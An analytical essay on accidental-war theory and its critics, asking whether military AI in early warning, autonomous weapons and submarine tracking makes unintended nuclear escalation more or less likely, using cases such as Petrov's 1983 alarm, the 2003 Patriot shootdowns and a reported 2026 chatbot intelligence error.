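# Does AI Make Accidental War More or Less Likely? Accidental-War Theory and Its Critics

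## What accidental-war theory claims, and the case that wars begin by decision

Accidental-war theory holds that false alarms, malfunctions and misread signals can start a war even when the leaders on both sides would rather stay at peace. American strategists developed much of it during the Cold War, when both superpowers kept nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes and it seemed that a faulty radar or a disobedient officer could lead to catastrophe.

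Many analysts now apply the theory to military uses of AI and conclude that automation makes escalation more likely. Some critics think good automation could reduce false alarms and give leaders more time. Others doubt that we can learn much about AI from Cold War nuclear cases. The oldest objection, which does not concern AI, is that wars begin when leaders decide to fight. This objection seriously weakens the popular version of the theory but only slightly weakens the version that Cold War strategists developed.

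An accidental war starts without a prior plan to fight, set off by a malfunction, a false alarm, an unauthorised act or a misread event. There is no undisputed example, so the usual illustrations are near misses. On 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, an electronic system failed at the command centre of North American air defence. For four minutes the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers, thought an attack might be under way. Planes loaded with hydrogen bombs rushed onto runways around the world, according to a press report reproduced in Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War*. The commander suspected a signal failure and did not alert the president.

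Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate military act leads to a wider or nuclear conflict that those who ordered the act did not intend. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, describes how this could begin. Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target purely because they suited the job. Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. If they had responded as though it were one, NATO would have been in a bigger war that it had not chosen. Better sensors would have helped in 1961 but not in Bosnia, because the missiles were real and the Serbs misjudged only the intention behind them.

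### Schelling's argument

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist and former RAND researcher, complained in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that novelists had given more thought to accidental war than analysts had. He rated one thriller, Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, above any non-fiction on how a war might start. He observed that accidents are easy to imagine, but that it is much harder to trace how one would lead to war.

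Schelling argued that decisions cause wars, not accidents, and that an accident matters when it triggers a decision. A meteor on a radar screen leads to war only if someone mistakes it for a missile and decides that firing is better than waiting. A government that wants to avoid accidental war therefore has to prevent accidents and also constrain what frightened people decide after one. Schelling saw this as a problem of deterrence, the same problem as planned attack but under worse conditions. Ordinarily, a leader's alternative to starting a war is peace, but in a crisis he thinks the alternative may be an imminent attack on his own country.

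Schelling used no algebra, but most of his reasoning can be expressed as one inequality. Suppose peace does no harm. Let F be the harm a leader expects from a war he starts, S the harm he expects from a war the enemy starts, and p his estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack if he waits. The expected harm is F if he strikes and p × S if he waits, so striking looks better once p is greater than F/S. If S is ten times F, p only has to be above 10 per cent. If S is a quarter larger than F, p has to be above 80 per cent. If S equals F, going first has no advantage, so no degree of suspicion is enough and he can wait for better evidence. On a quiet day p is so close to zero that even a very large S doesn't make striking look better, but a false alarm raises p for a few minutes.

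Schelling thought the whole idea of accidental war rests on the premise that going first brings an enormous advantage. Without that advantage, he found it hard to see how a false alarm or a moment's panic could lead anyone to start a full-scale war. When the advantage exists, the danger reinforces itself because each side knows the other is making the same calculation. Preemption means striking first because one believes the other side is about to strike, so each side may strike to forestall the other's preemption.

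The inequality also shows a dilemma he saw in deterrence. A force that can retaliate raises F for the enemy and makes him more careful, but a force that can destroy his missiles on the ground raises S and makes him quicker to shoot in a scare.

Schelling's solution was to build forces that can survive an attack. Hardened silos, submarines and mobile missiles give a country second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which brings S down towards F. He argued that the owner can then wait and check, and that the enemy, knowing this, has less reason to fear a hasty strike and can wait too.

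Better warning can also protect a force by giving it time to launch before incoming missiles land. But that protection depends on launch on warning, a policy of firing after sensors detect an attack but before it arrives. At each alarm, leaders must then choose between risking a war over nothing and risking the loss of their means to retaliate.

It follows that a system can be prone to accidents without being prone to accidental war. Schelling's example was the practice of keeping some nuclear bombers in the air at all times. He wrote that even if critics are right that bombers have more accidents in flight than on the ground, the airborne ones are safe from a surprise attack. The United States therefore has less need to act on ambiguous evidence, and the Soviet Union has less cause to expect a panicky American strike, so the practice could lower the risk of war while causing more accidents.

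Schelling doubted for similar reasons that disarmament would prevent accidental war. Fewer weapons might mean fewer accidents, but a small, vulnerable arsenal makes both its owner and its enemy nervous. He also worried that after an incident both sides would be on high alert and neither would dare to stand down first. False alarms are more likely in that state, and each side is readier to believe them.

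Schelling reached all of this by deduction. He examined no war and no actual false alarm, and he mostly treated each side as a single mind weighing its options. Later writers looked at the organisations that stand between the radar and the leader. The sociologist Charles Perrow blamed the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on the system rather than its operators, as Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) recounts. His normal accident theory holds that complex systems whose parts act quickly on one another will sometimes fail however well people run them. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives on US nuclear weapons and found a run of close calls, though how close some of them came is disputed. In a later review, The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, Sagan argued that extra safeguards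 can make matters worse because each one adds complexity and false confidence. In August 2007, a B-52 carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without its pilots knowing, because everyone had assumed that someone else would check. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, analysed the danger of inadvertence in the superpowers' command and control in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993). The National Security Archive (2019) describes him as the most persistent critic of launch on warning. This work complicates Schelling's remedy, because survivable missiles give a leader time to wait, but a fallible organisation can waste that time or give the leader bad information.

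### The wars on record

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth for *The Causes of War*, and reported that it was hard to find one that proved accidental on investigation. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) build on that finding in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, a chapter about deterring China from attacking Taiwan. They argue that a mishap can give a government a pretext for war but cannot cause one. They point to the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision between a Chinese fighter and a US spy plane in 2001. People died in both incidents, but neither created a serious prospect of war.

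Japanese army officers seized Mukden in 1931 without authority from Tokyo, which Blainey treats as a rare case of soldiers acting without their government. He declined to class it as an accident. That seems right, since the officers meant to take the city, but whether a war is classed as accidental depends heavily on whose decision counts.

The political scientist Stephen Quackenbush makes the most direct attack on the theory in *The problem with accidental war* (2023). He examines whether the theory is valid in its strong form, in which a crisis spirals out of control and war breaks out although no one has decided on it. The First World War is supposed to be the prime example, but he concludes from modern research that it began in deliberate choices. He then considers what the lack of accidental wars means for theories that rely on them, including theories of deterrence, bargaining theories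 and the spiral model, in which each side's precautions alarm the other until they fight.

This could have large consequences for deterrence theory, part of which relies on what Schelling, in other work, called "the threat that leaves something to chance." A leader making this threat deliberately lets a crisis become hard to control to frighten the opponent into giving way. If wars never start without a decision, the uncertainty has to be about what a frightened opponent will decide, and the theorist has to explain why that opponent would choose war.

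Experts on 1914 disagree more than Quackenbush's conclusion suggests. Lindley's *Is War Rational?* (2001) compares three of them. Stephen Van Evera blamed a "cult of the offensive" that made war look easy to win with few losses. Sagan thought the offensive plans were rational responses to political aims and alliance commitments. Jack Levy held that several governments saw advantages in a limited war but none wanted or expected a world war. Marc Trachtenberg, in work reviewed by the diplomatic history forum H-Diplo/ISSF, found that leaders in Germany, Russia and France all considered going to war then to avoid a worse war later. The political scientist John Vasquez thought the question of how the war started was still open, and more debated than before, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *How and why WWI started is still debated* (2014).

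In all these accounts, governments ordered the ultimatums and mobilisations, but they differ on how far anyone foresaw the result. That makes 1914 a poor example of accidental war but a fair one of inadvertent escalation. Kapitonenko (2026) comes close to this view in *Mistaken and Accidental Wars*, where he describes a series of steps, many of them meant defensively, that together made backing down politically impossible. He considers the distinction between accidental and deliberate war misleading in general, since most wars result from leaders taking risks under uncertainty.

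Crises that stopped short of full-scale war add to the case that wars begin by decision. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, describes occasions when leaders had a reason to escalate but held back. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States did not retaliate after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three US soldiers, and in April Iran fired a large salvo of drones and missiles at Israel. Neither attack led to full-scale war. Lin-Greenberg argues that conflict is a chain of actions and reactions, and that leaders often choose to respond in ways that reduce tensions.

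These cases are good evidence that a shock seldom pushes p very high. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, because the leaders involved knew roughly what had happened and did not have to respond within minutes to save their weapons.

### What a decision can rest on

Schelling would have agreed with Quackenbush that someone has to decide to start a war, but he worried about decisions based on false beliefs. Counting wars that nobody chose cannot measure how often leaders make such decisions. Lindley asked how anyone classifying wars should decide when a calculation from false information becomes a miscalculation. Kapitonenko's test is whether the choice was a bad bet given the information reasonably available at the time. By that test, a leader who fires on a convincing false alarm may have made no mistake, despite starting a war that neither side wanted.

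The Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 is the best-known candidate for an accidental war. In early May the Soviet Union warned Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. The report was false. Bar-Zohar (2017), in *The War Nobody Wanted*, treats the warning as the first major misstep in a war that almost every party helped to cause by mistake. Moscow did not intend to start a war either, according to *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War*.

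Karsh (2017), in *An Inevitable Conflict*, rejects this reading, and his strongest evidence is the order of events. On 14 May Egypt put its forces on the highest alert and began moving two armoured divisions into Sinai. The same day its chief of staff flew to Damascus, looked for the Israeli troops and reported that he had found none. Egyptian military intelligence and a United Nations inspection confirmed this, but Egypt continued the deployment. President Nasser had the UN buffer force removed. On 21 May he told his cabinet that closing the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping would make war certain, and he closed it the next day.

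Karsh goes further and argues that Arab rejection of Israel made another war inevitable, but the dates don't support so broad a claim. They do show that the false report no longer drove Egyptian decisions well before the fighting, so the 1967 war does not qualify as accidental. The report started the crisis, but other people caught the error within days, and Nasser pressed on because the crisis was raising his standing in the Arab world.

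The 1967 war fits Schelling's point about the first blow much better. Nasser assured Jordan's King Hussein that an Israeli air strike would destroy no more than 15 to 20 per cent of Egypt's air force, so Egypt seemed to have little to lose by waiting. On 5 June Israel struck first and destroyed that air force on the ground within three hours.

The other reply is that the long record of wars may be a poor guide to nuclear war. In most of Blainey's wars, armies needed days or weeks to move, which left time to find out that a report was false. Nuclear missiles leave only minutes, and the history of states that face each other with them is short. No false alarm has led to nuclear war, including the Soviet one of 1983, which the duty officer judged to be an error. But 77 years without such a war, counting from the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, only loosely limit how high the risk could be. If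 the risk were 3.8 per cent every year, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 77 years without a nuclear war. The record is also consistent with a risk close to zero, so it gives little support to either side.

### Three questions for an AI system

Someone has to decide on war, or to have already handed that decision to a machine. This raises three questions about any AI system in a military chain of command. Does it change the number of false signals, and so how often p jumps? Does it change the chance that somebody catches a false signal before acting on it? Does it make waiting more or less dangerous, by changing how easily forces can be destroyed or how much time they have to respond? A system can do well on the first question and badly on the third. For example, a warning network that seldom raises a false alarm may persuade a government that it can safely rely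 on launching within minutes, which would leave nobody time to question the rare false alarm that does occur.

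## The arguments that AI raises or lowers the risk

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, has studied for years whether AI makes escalation more likely. *When Speed Kills* (2019) examines lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. It focuses on how these weapons could affect arms races, crises and escalation during a war by speeding up military operations or reducing human control over battlefield decisions.

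AI's speed gives governments a reason to race to automate their weapons. A remotely piloted drone has to wait for a signal from its operator, so a country that keeps its operators may fear losing to one that doesn't. Reduced human control makes the race harder to slow, because a drone can look the same whether a person or a program chooses its targets. A government that can't tell which is choosing may assume it's a program.

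In a crisis, speed makes striking first more valuable. Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed could let a country win sooner but also lose sooner, according to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The effect of reduced control is harder to predict. A leader who might be unable to recall his weapons has a reason not to send them out, but he could also use the danger to frighten an opponent, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away his steering wheel. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that this tactic is flawed because automation is software, which is difficult to show to an enemy. A leader may therefore give up control and be unable to prove that he has.

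Once a war has begun, AI's speed leaves commanders less time to notice a mistake, and reduced human control leaves fewer people able to notice it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a city would not recover from a nuclear strike.

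Horowitz treats all of this as unsettled and stresses that nobody knows how capable military AI will become and that its programming is opaque. In remarks that NTI reported, he saw some risk in automating early warning but a potentially large risk in how conventional autonomous weapons affect crises.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, are much surer that autonomous weapons will undermine strategic stability. They expect the weapons to spread, to set off an arms race and to make crises more likely to escalate. Nuclear weapons need ores and centrifuges that governments can monitor, whereas autonomy depends largely on civilian technology. For example, the laser sensors in self-driving cars once cost five figures but had fallen to a few hundred dollars. They compare autonomous weapons to Cold War missiles with several separately aimed warheads,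 which emerged from the arms race and made each side more afraid of a first strike.

Altmann and Sauer accept that armed forces have a reason for restraint, since autonomous weapons could destroy their own side's troops before anyone could step in, but they doubt that restraint would survive competition. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but might have to reconsider if a rival did. His remark shows that officials feel competitive pressure, but not that they will give in to it, and Horowitz is less pessimistic on that point.

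### Early warning

A warning algorithm has to learn from examples, but there is no large record of nuclear attacks to train it on. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have to use simulated data, which makes hidden flaws more likely. Outsiders might also hack the software or feed it false signals. A government that trusted it completely might cut its watch crews, leaving nobody to recognize a false alarm as the Soviet duty officer did in 1983.

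The argument that AI lowers the risk is that software could recognise a launch sooner than people can, which would give leaders more of the 10 to 30 minutes before warheads land. It might also raise fewer false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or pick out the odd readings of a faulty sensor.

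The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Past launches provide real data on what a launch looks like, but not on whether a new one is the start of a war. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) gives the example of software that detects a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees the label "fueling" may look for more information, whereas the label "preparing to launch" is already an inference, which may be wrong.

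Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, worries about convincing but false data. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything that a real attack would produce. That depends partly on how the AI receives its data, since an AI with a separate feed from each radar could have compared the tape with the radar data. The United States already looks for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radar. Depp and Scharre ask whether it should also require two algorithms trained on different data. This would guard against a fault in one of them, but both could still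 learn the same mistaken idea of an attack from their simulations.

Even if AI reduces false alarms, it might not make anyone safer, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. Army investigators found this bias among the crews whose Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm in 1 of every 100 checks, and its crews fail to catch 1 in 100 of those false alarms. One check in 10,000 then produces an uncaught false alarm. If AI cuts false alarms to 1 in 1,000 checks, but the crews come to trust the system and fail to catch 20 in 100, the rate of uncaught false alarms doubles to 2 in 10,000 checks. In this example, AI lowers that rate only if crews miss fewer than 10 in 100 false alarms.

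If a real attack came in one check out of a million, and the system always detected it, about 1 alarm in 10,000 would be genuine before the improvement and about 1 in 1,000 afterwards. The crews in this example would be wrong to relax, because an alarm from the better system would still almost certainly be false.

Software can also reduce false alarms simply by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then miss more real attacks. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worried most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worried most about failing to detect a surprise strike on their nuclear forces. China might therefore set the same software to raise an alarm on weaker evidence than the United States would.

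### The speed of war

AI could also raise nuclear risk without being used in nuclear warning systems. If it makes conventional war much faster, a government may fear losing its forces or leaders before anyone can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this fear could push governments towards launch on warning or authorising officers in advance to fire. Either policy would make any false alarm more dangerous, including one unrelated to AI. Time pressure also makes people rely on intuition when they most need to deliberate.

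He also gives the opposing argument, that plans for using nuclear weapons often assume a conventional war is going badly and time is short, so a rapid defeat would not be a wholly new problem. This is only partly reassuring, because a plan for defeat may be a plan to use nuclear weapons, and having one ready gives leaders no extra time to find out whether they are really losing.

Horowitz acknowledges that his reply is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the other side also uses those satellites for its nuclear forces, it may think its deterrent is under attack. As with the Tomahawks in Bosnia, the danger would be inadvertent escalation, which better sensors would not prevent.

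*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers how smaller wars could draw in the great powers. According to the paper, AI is somewhat likely to make these wars escalate more often in the near term, through autonomous weapons in proxy wars and shorter decision times. AI-generated disinformation would also make crises harder to calm, although better communication and warning tools could offset or even reverse that effect. These predictions are based on expert judgment rather than measurement.

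Current practice makes the conventional route more pressing. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon. It is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its recent operations in Iran.

### Tracking missiles and submarines

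Second-strike capability depends heavily on hiding. Drones could watch the vehicles that carry mobile missiles, and sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. Algorithms could combine the data fast enough to track both in near real time. In Schelling's terms, this lowers F for the country doing the tracking and raises S for the country being tracked, so it takes less suspicion for either country to prefer striking first.

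The practical obstacles are large. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once, pass the locations to its forces and hit the launchers before they moved. Suppose a hypothetical country has 40 mobile nuclear missiles and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, two would survive, and they could destroy two cities. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and can't easily communicate. Horowitz adds that monitoring even the choke points would require so many sensors that better batteries and smaller electronics would matter as well as better AI.

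He concedes that the danger would grow if AI and these other technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. AI already has. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average researcher expected algorithms to be doing mathematical research in about 45 years, and they are doing it now. The remaining limits are mostly physical. But a government could adopt a more dangerous policy without proof that its submarines are visible. Horowitz and colleagues thought AI was more likely to make a disarming strike seem possible than to make one possible.

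### Keeping control

Some of the most alarming scenarios involve governments putting nuclear weapons on drones. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, though Horowitz notes disagreement over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. A nuclear missile also flies without a crew, but launching one is already a decision to attack. Depp and Scharre point out that a government could send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol without having decided to attack, and would then depend on the drone's software and radio link. In 2017, the US Army lost contact with a small drone, which flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver.

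Horowitz replies that armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control. The US military tests its systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI has slowed adoption. When the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, which can fly without a crew, the general in charge of the bomber force said he wanted people on board for nuclear missions. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options. Long-endurance drones might even help a country with few nuclear weapons, because they could stay at sea or in the air for months and survive a first strike.

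The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep human control over nuclear weapons, and China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use them. Lin finds such wording too loose because a fully automated system could still process the sensor data and produce a high-confidence recommendation for the president to launch. The president would make the decision, but only with information the system supplied.

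Lin's claim that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision is slightly too strong. Schwartz and Horowitz quote two American analysts, Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because faster missiles leave too little time to react. The idea has few supporters, and even most scholars who are optimistic about nuclear uses of AI want humans to make the decision.

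### Overconfidence and distrust

The arguments on both sides could be right at different times. Horowitz divides the life of a military technology into three stages. In the first, people overestimate how well it works. Automation bias is most likely at this stage, and so is serious harm to strategic stability, the condition in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. In the second stage, which he calls a trust gap, the technology has improved but its users have lost faith in it, perhaps after some accidents. The third stage is calibration, when users' trust matches the technology's performance.

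A trust gap can also do harm. Union generals in the American Civil War kept their soldiers on familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better designs were available. In a warning centre, an officer who distrusts a good algorithm may ignore its evidence that an alarm is false. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap could still be useful in missile warning, because a slightly sceptical crew would be less prone to automation bias.

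On this account, the risk is highest midway through AI's progress, when enthusiasm is high enough for deployment but the software still has faults. Commanders won't deploy software that is obviously poor, and very good software will cause fewer accidents. Horowitz proposes teaching operators and leaders what algorithms can and can't do.

The model is better at identifying errors than at predicting when they will occur. Horowitz notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a cycle of hype, and that people differ in how much they know about AI. A general could be overconfident about a program that the watch crew distrusts. People also need feedback to calibrate their trust in a system. Nuclear warning crews can learn from false alarms, but without real attacks they can't learn how many attacks the system would miss.

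### Whether insecure states take more risks

Horowitz's main prediction is that states unsure of their second-strike capability will take greater risks with AI. A state that can retaliate even after being struck first loses less if its sensors miss an attack, so it has less reason to accept unreliable automation for speed. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States to accept it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly suggests that automated nuclear decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

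The best historical case is Perimeter, the "dead hand" system the Soviet Union reportedly built in the 1980s. Accounts differ, and some former officials said it never entered service. In the usual version, leaders would switch it on during a crisis, and sensors would monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one and the military high command stayed silent for a set time, the system would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker.

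Perimeter fits the prediction, since its purpose was to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. Moscow kept it secret from the Americans, and former Soviet officers said it was meant to relieve pressure on their own leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning if they knew retaliation was certain. The system is hard to classify as simply a risky use of AI, because it made an accidental launch easier but gave leaders less reason to launch in haste, and nobody can say which effect was larger.

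Other cases fit as well. Russia, which is weaker than the United States in conventional forces, has shown interest in nuclear-armed drones, and China has invested in AI to help it detect a disarming strike. The United States has been more reluctant. But Horowitz and his co-authors discussed Perimeter and the Chinese case when they first made the argument in 2019, so neither is an independent test of it. The Soviet Union also had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, so calling it insecure means judging by its leaders' fears rather than its arsenal. That risks inferring the fear from the automation it is supposed to explain.

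China's 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of launch is evidence against the prediction, because China was worried about its deterrent and still made much the same promise as a more confident state. The evidence is weak, since the promise allows a great deal of automation in early warning.

States may also automate for other reasons. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a government could do so to make its nuclear threats more believable, and their survey experiments in Britain gave this some support, though not consistently. That motive could appeal even to a state with an entirely secure arsenal. Horowitz also suggests that autocrats may want machines because they distrust their own soldiers. Russia, China and North Korea are all autocracies, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour whether insecurity or the type of government matters more. An insecure democracy, or an autocracy that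 trusted its arsenal, would be a better test.

A state may also be more confident that some of its weapons would survive a first strike than others. American submarines would probably survive, but missiles in silos might not, so leaders may still feel pressure to launch the silo missiles on warning. Lin argues that getting rid of such vulnerable missiles would reduce the danger from false alarms, with or without AI. Horowitz's prediction remains a plausible account of one motive for automation, and he himself calls it an empirical question. If he is right, better surveillance could increase the danger in two ways, by making states insecure and by making them more willing to risk automation as a result.

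### What rivals could agree on

Horowitz hopes to reduce these risks through confidence-building measures, steps such as notifications and information-sharing that help rivals avoid a war neither wants. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. He also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the two navies shared information to prevent misunderstandings. He acknowledges that the US-Soviet agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

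A shared commitment to human control over nuclear launches would address the danger more directly. But states afraid of losing their leaders in a first strike have the most to gain from an automatic trigger, so they may be the least willing to sign. Rivals may also hesitate to share safety methods that would make each other's weapons more effective.

Lin is more pessimistic about formal limits on AI. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but even an inspector inside a computer centre could not be sure what the software was for. He puts more faith in restraint that each country imposes on itself, and lists conditions that make a use of AI less risky, including low stakes, time for people to review the output and a clear way to check whether it was right. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on all three. When software decides whether an attack has begun, the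 stakes are high, people have little time to review its output, and during a crisis they may be unable to check it until the warheads would have arrived.

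## Cold War false alarms and later failures of automated systems

Stanislav Petrov faced an alarm of that kind shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. He was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites, which detected missiles by their hot exhaust. A siren sounded and his screen showed a missile coming from the United States, then four more. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

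Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were about even. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. Radar crews saw nothing, but this was only weak reassurance at first because a real missile would have taken some minutes to come over their horizon. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

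War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, pairs this incident with the American training-tape alarm of 1979 and stresses that in both cases people waited long enough to find the mistake. The Americans could check the warning against raw data from their satellites and radars. Petrov had to report before radar, his second source, could show whether the attack was real. If he had confirmed the attack, the decision would have passed to the general staff and the country's leaders, who might also have waited for the radar data.

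### The Patriot shootdowns

The crews of American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, had less time and less information in the 2003 Iraq war. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border tracked a British Tornado returning to base. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen aboard.

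A British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might use. The crew had trained mainly to recognise generic threats rather than to spot false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew could not easily compare what they saw with what others saw.

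On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In Paul Scharre's account, the army had by then begun keeping launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false ballistic-missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare for a decision on whether to fire. The software was still set to fire automatically, so making the launchers ready caused a launch.

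The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software. This approach might have suited a heavy missile attack, but over Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a very small error rate made it likely that friendly pilots would die.

The Patriot shootdowns could not have started a war, since the victims were allies, but they are the clearest of these cases of a human check failing. Petrov had a reason to doubt his screen that was independent of the satellites: his idea of what a first strike would look like. The Patriot crew had only the Tornado's silence, which seemed to confirm what the software had already indicated.

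### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also used AI to write up the conclusion in the military's usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like conventional analysis.

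The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.

All of this depends on four anonymous sources, with no official account to compare with theirs. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the news agency AFP also contacted US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and got no immediate reply.

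One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, says the episode could have led to human extinction. This overlooks that American commanders would have had to go through with the boarding, and that China would have had to respond with force and then keep escalating. In 1993, without AI, the United States wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China responded by demanding an apology. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, but it would still have been far from a war between the two countries.

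The error did not depend on machine speed either, since the analyst had time to write a report and others had time to read it and plan an operation. The case is evidence that AI can produce false signals and make them harder to recognise, but not that it makes leaders decide faster or gives them more reason to strike first.

It would help to know why officials re-examined the evidence. A review that is automatically prompted by any plan to board a Chinese ship should work as a safeguard next time, but one that took place only because a sceptical officer happened to ask a question may not happen again.

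### Luck or safeguards

The argument over Cold War near misses is uncertain in the same way. Sagan's best-known examples come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 25 October a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to their aircraft believing that war might have begun. An official drove onto the runway to stop them. Two days later an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Siberian airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.

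On 28 October a radar station picked up a satellite near Cuba just as someone loaded a test tape simulating a missile attack. Its operators reported a real attack and realised their mistake only when no explosion occurred.

Sagan treated American nuclear command as a hard test for normal accident theory. The rival view, high reliability theory, holds that well-run professional organisations can almost eliminate serious accidents. If that theory holds anywhere, it should hold for nuclear command, which had generous funding, strict discipline and every reason to avoid mistakes. Sagan found repeated failures even there, and thought common sense, luck and the restraint of people outside the organisation had done more to prevent disaster than its safeguards had.

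Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, takes a similar view and adds that the people who averted disaster were often disobeying protocol. By contrast, Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concludes that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been careful, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war.

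A near miss always includes a failure and a recovery, so both sides can cite the same incident. Which side it supports depends on whether the organisation could have counted on the recovery. The official on the Wisconsin runway was improvising, which supports Sagan. The radar alarm is better evidence for the safeguards. Nobody launched while waiting to see whether the missile was real, and the United States could wait because one missile could not have destroyed its forces. Schelling expected this benefit from a force that can survive an attack.

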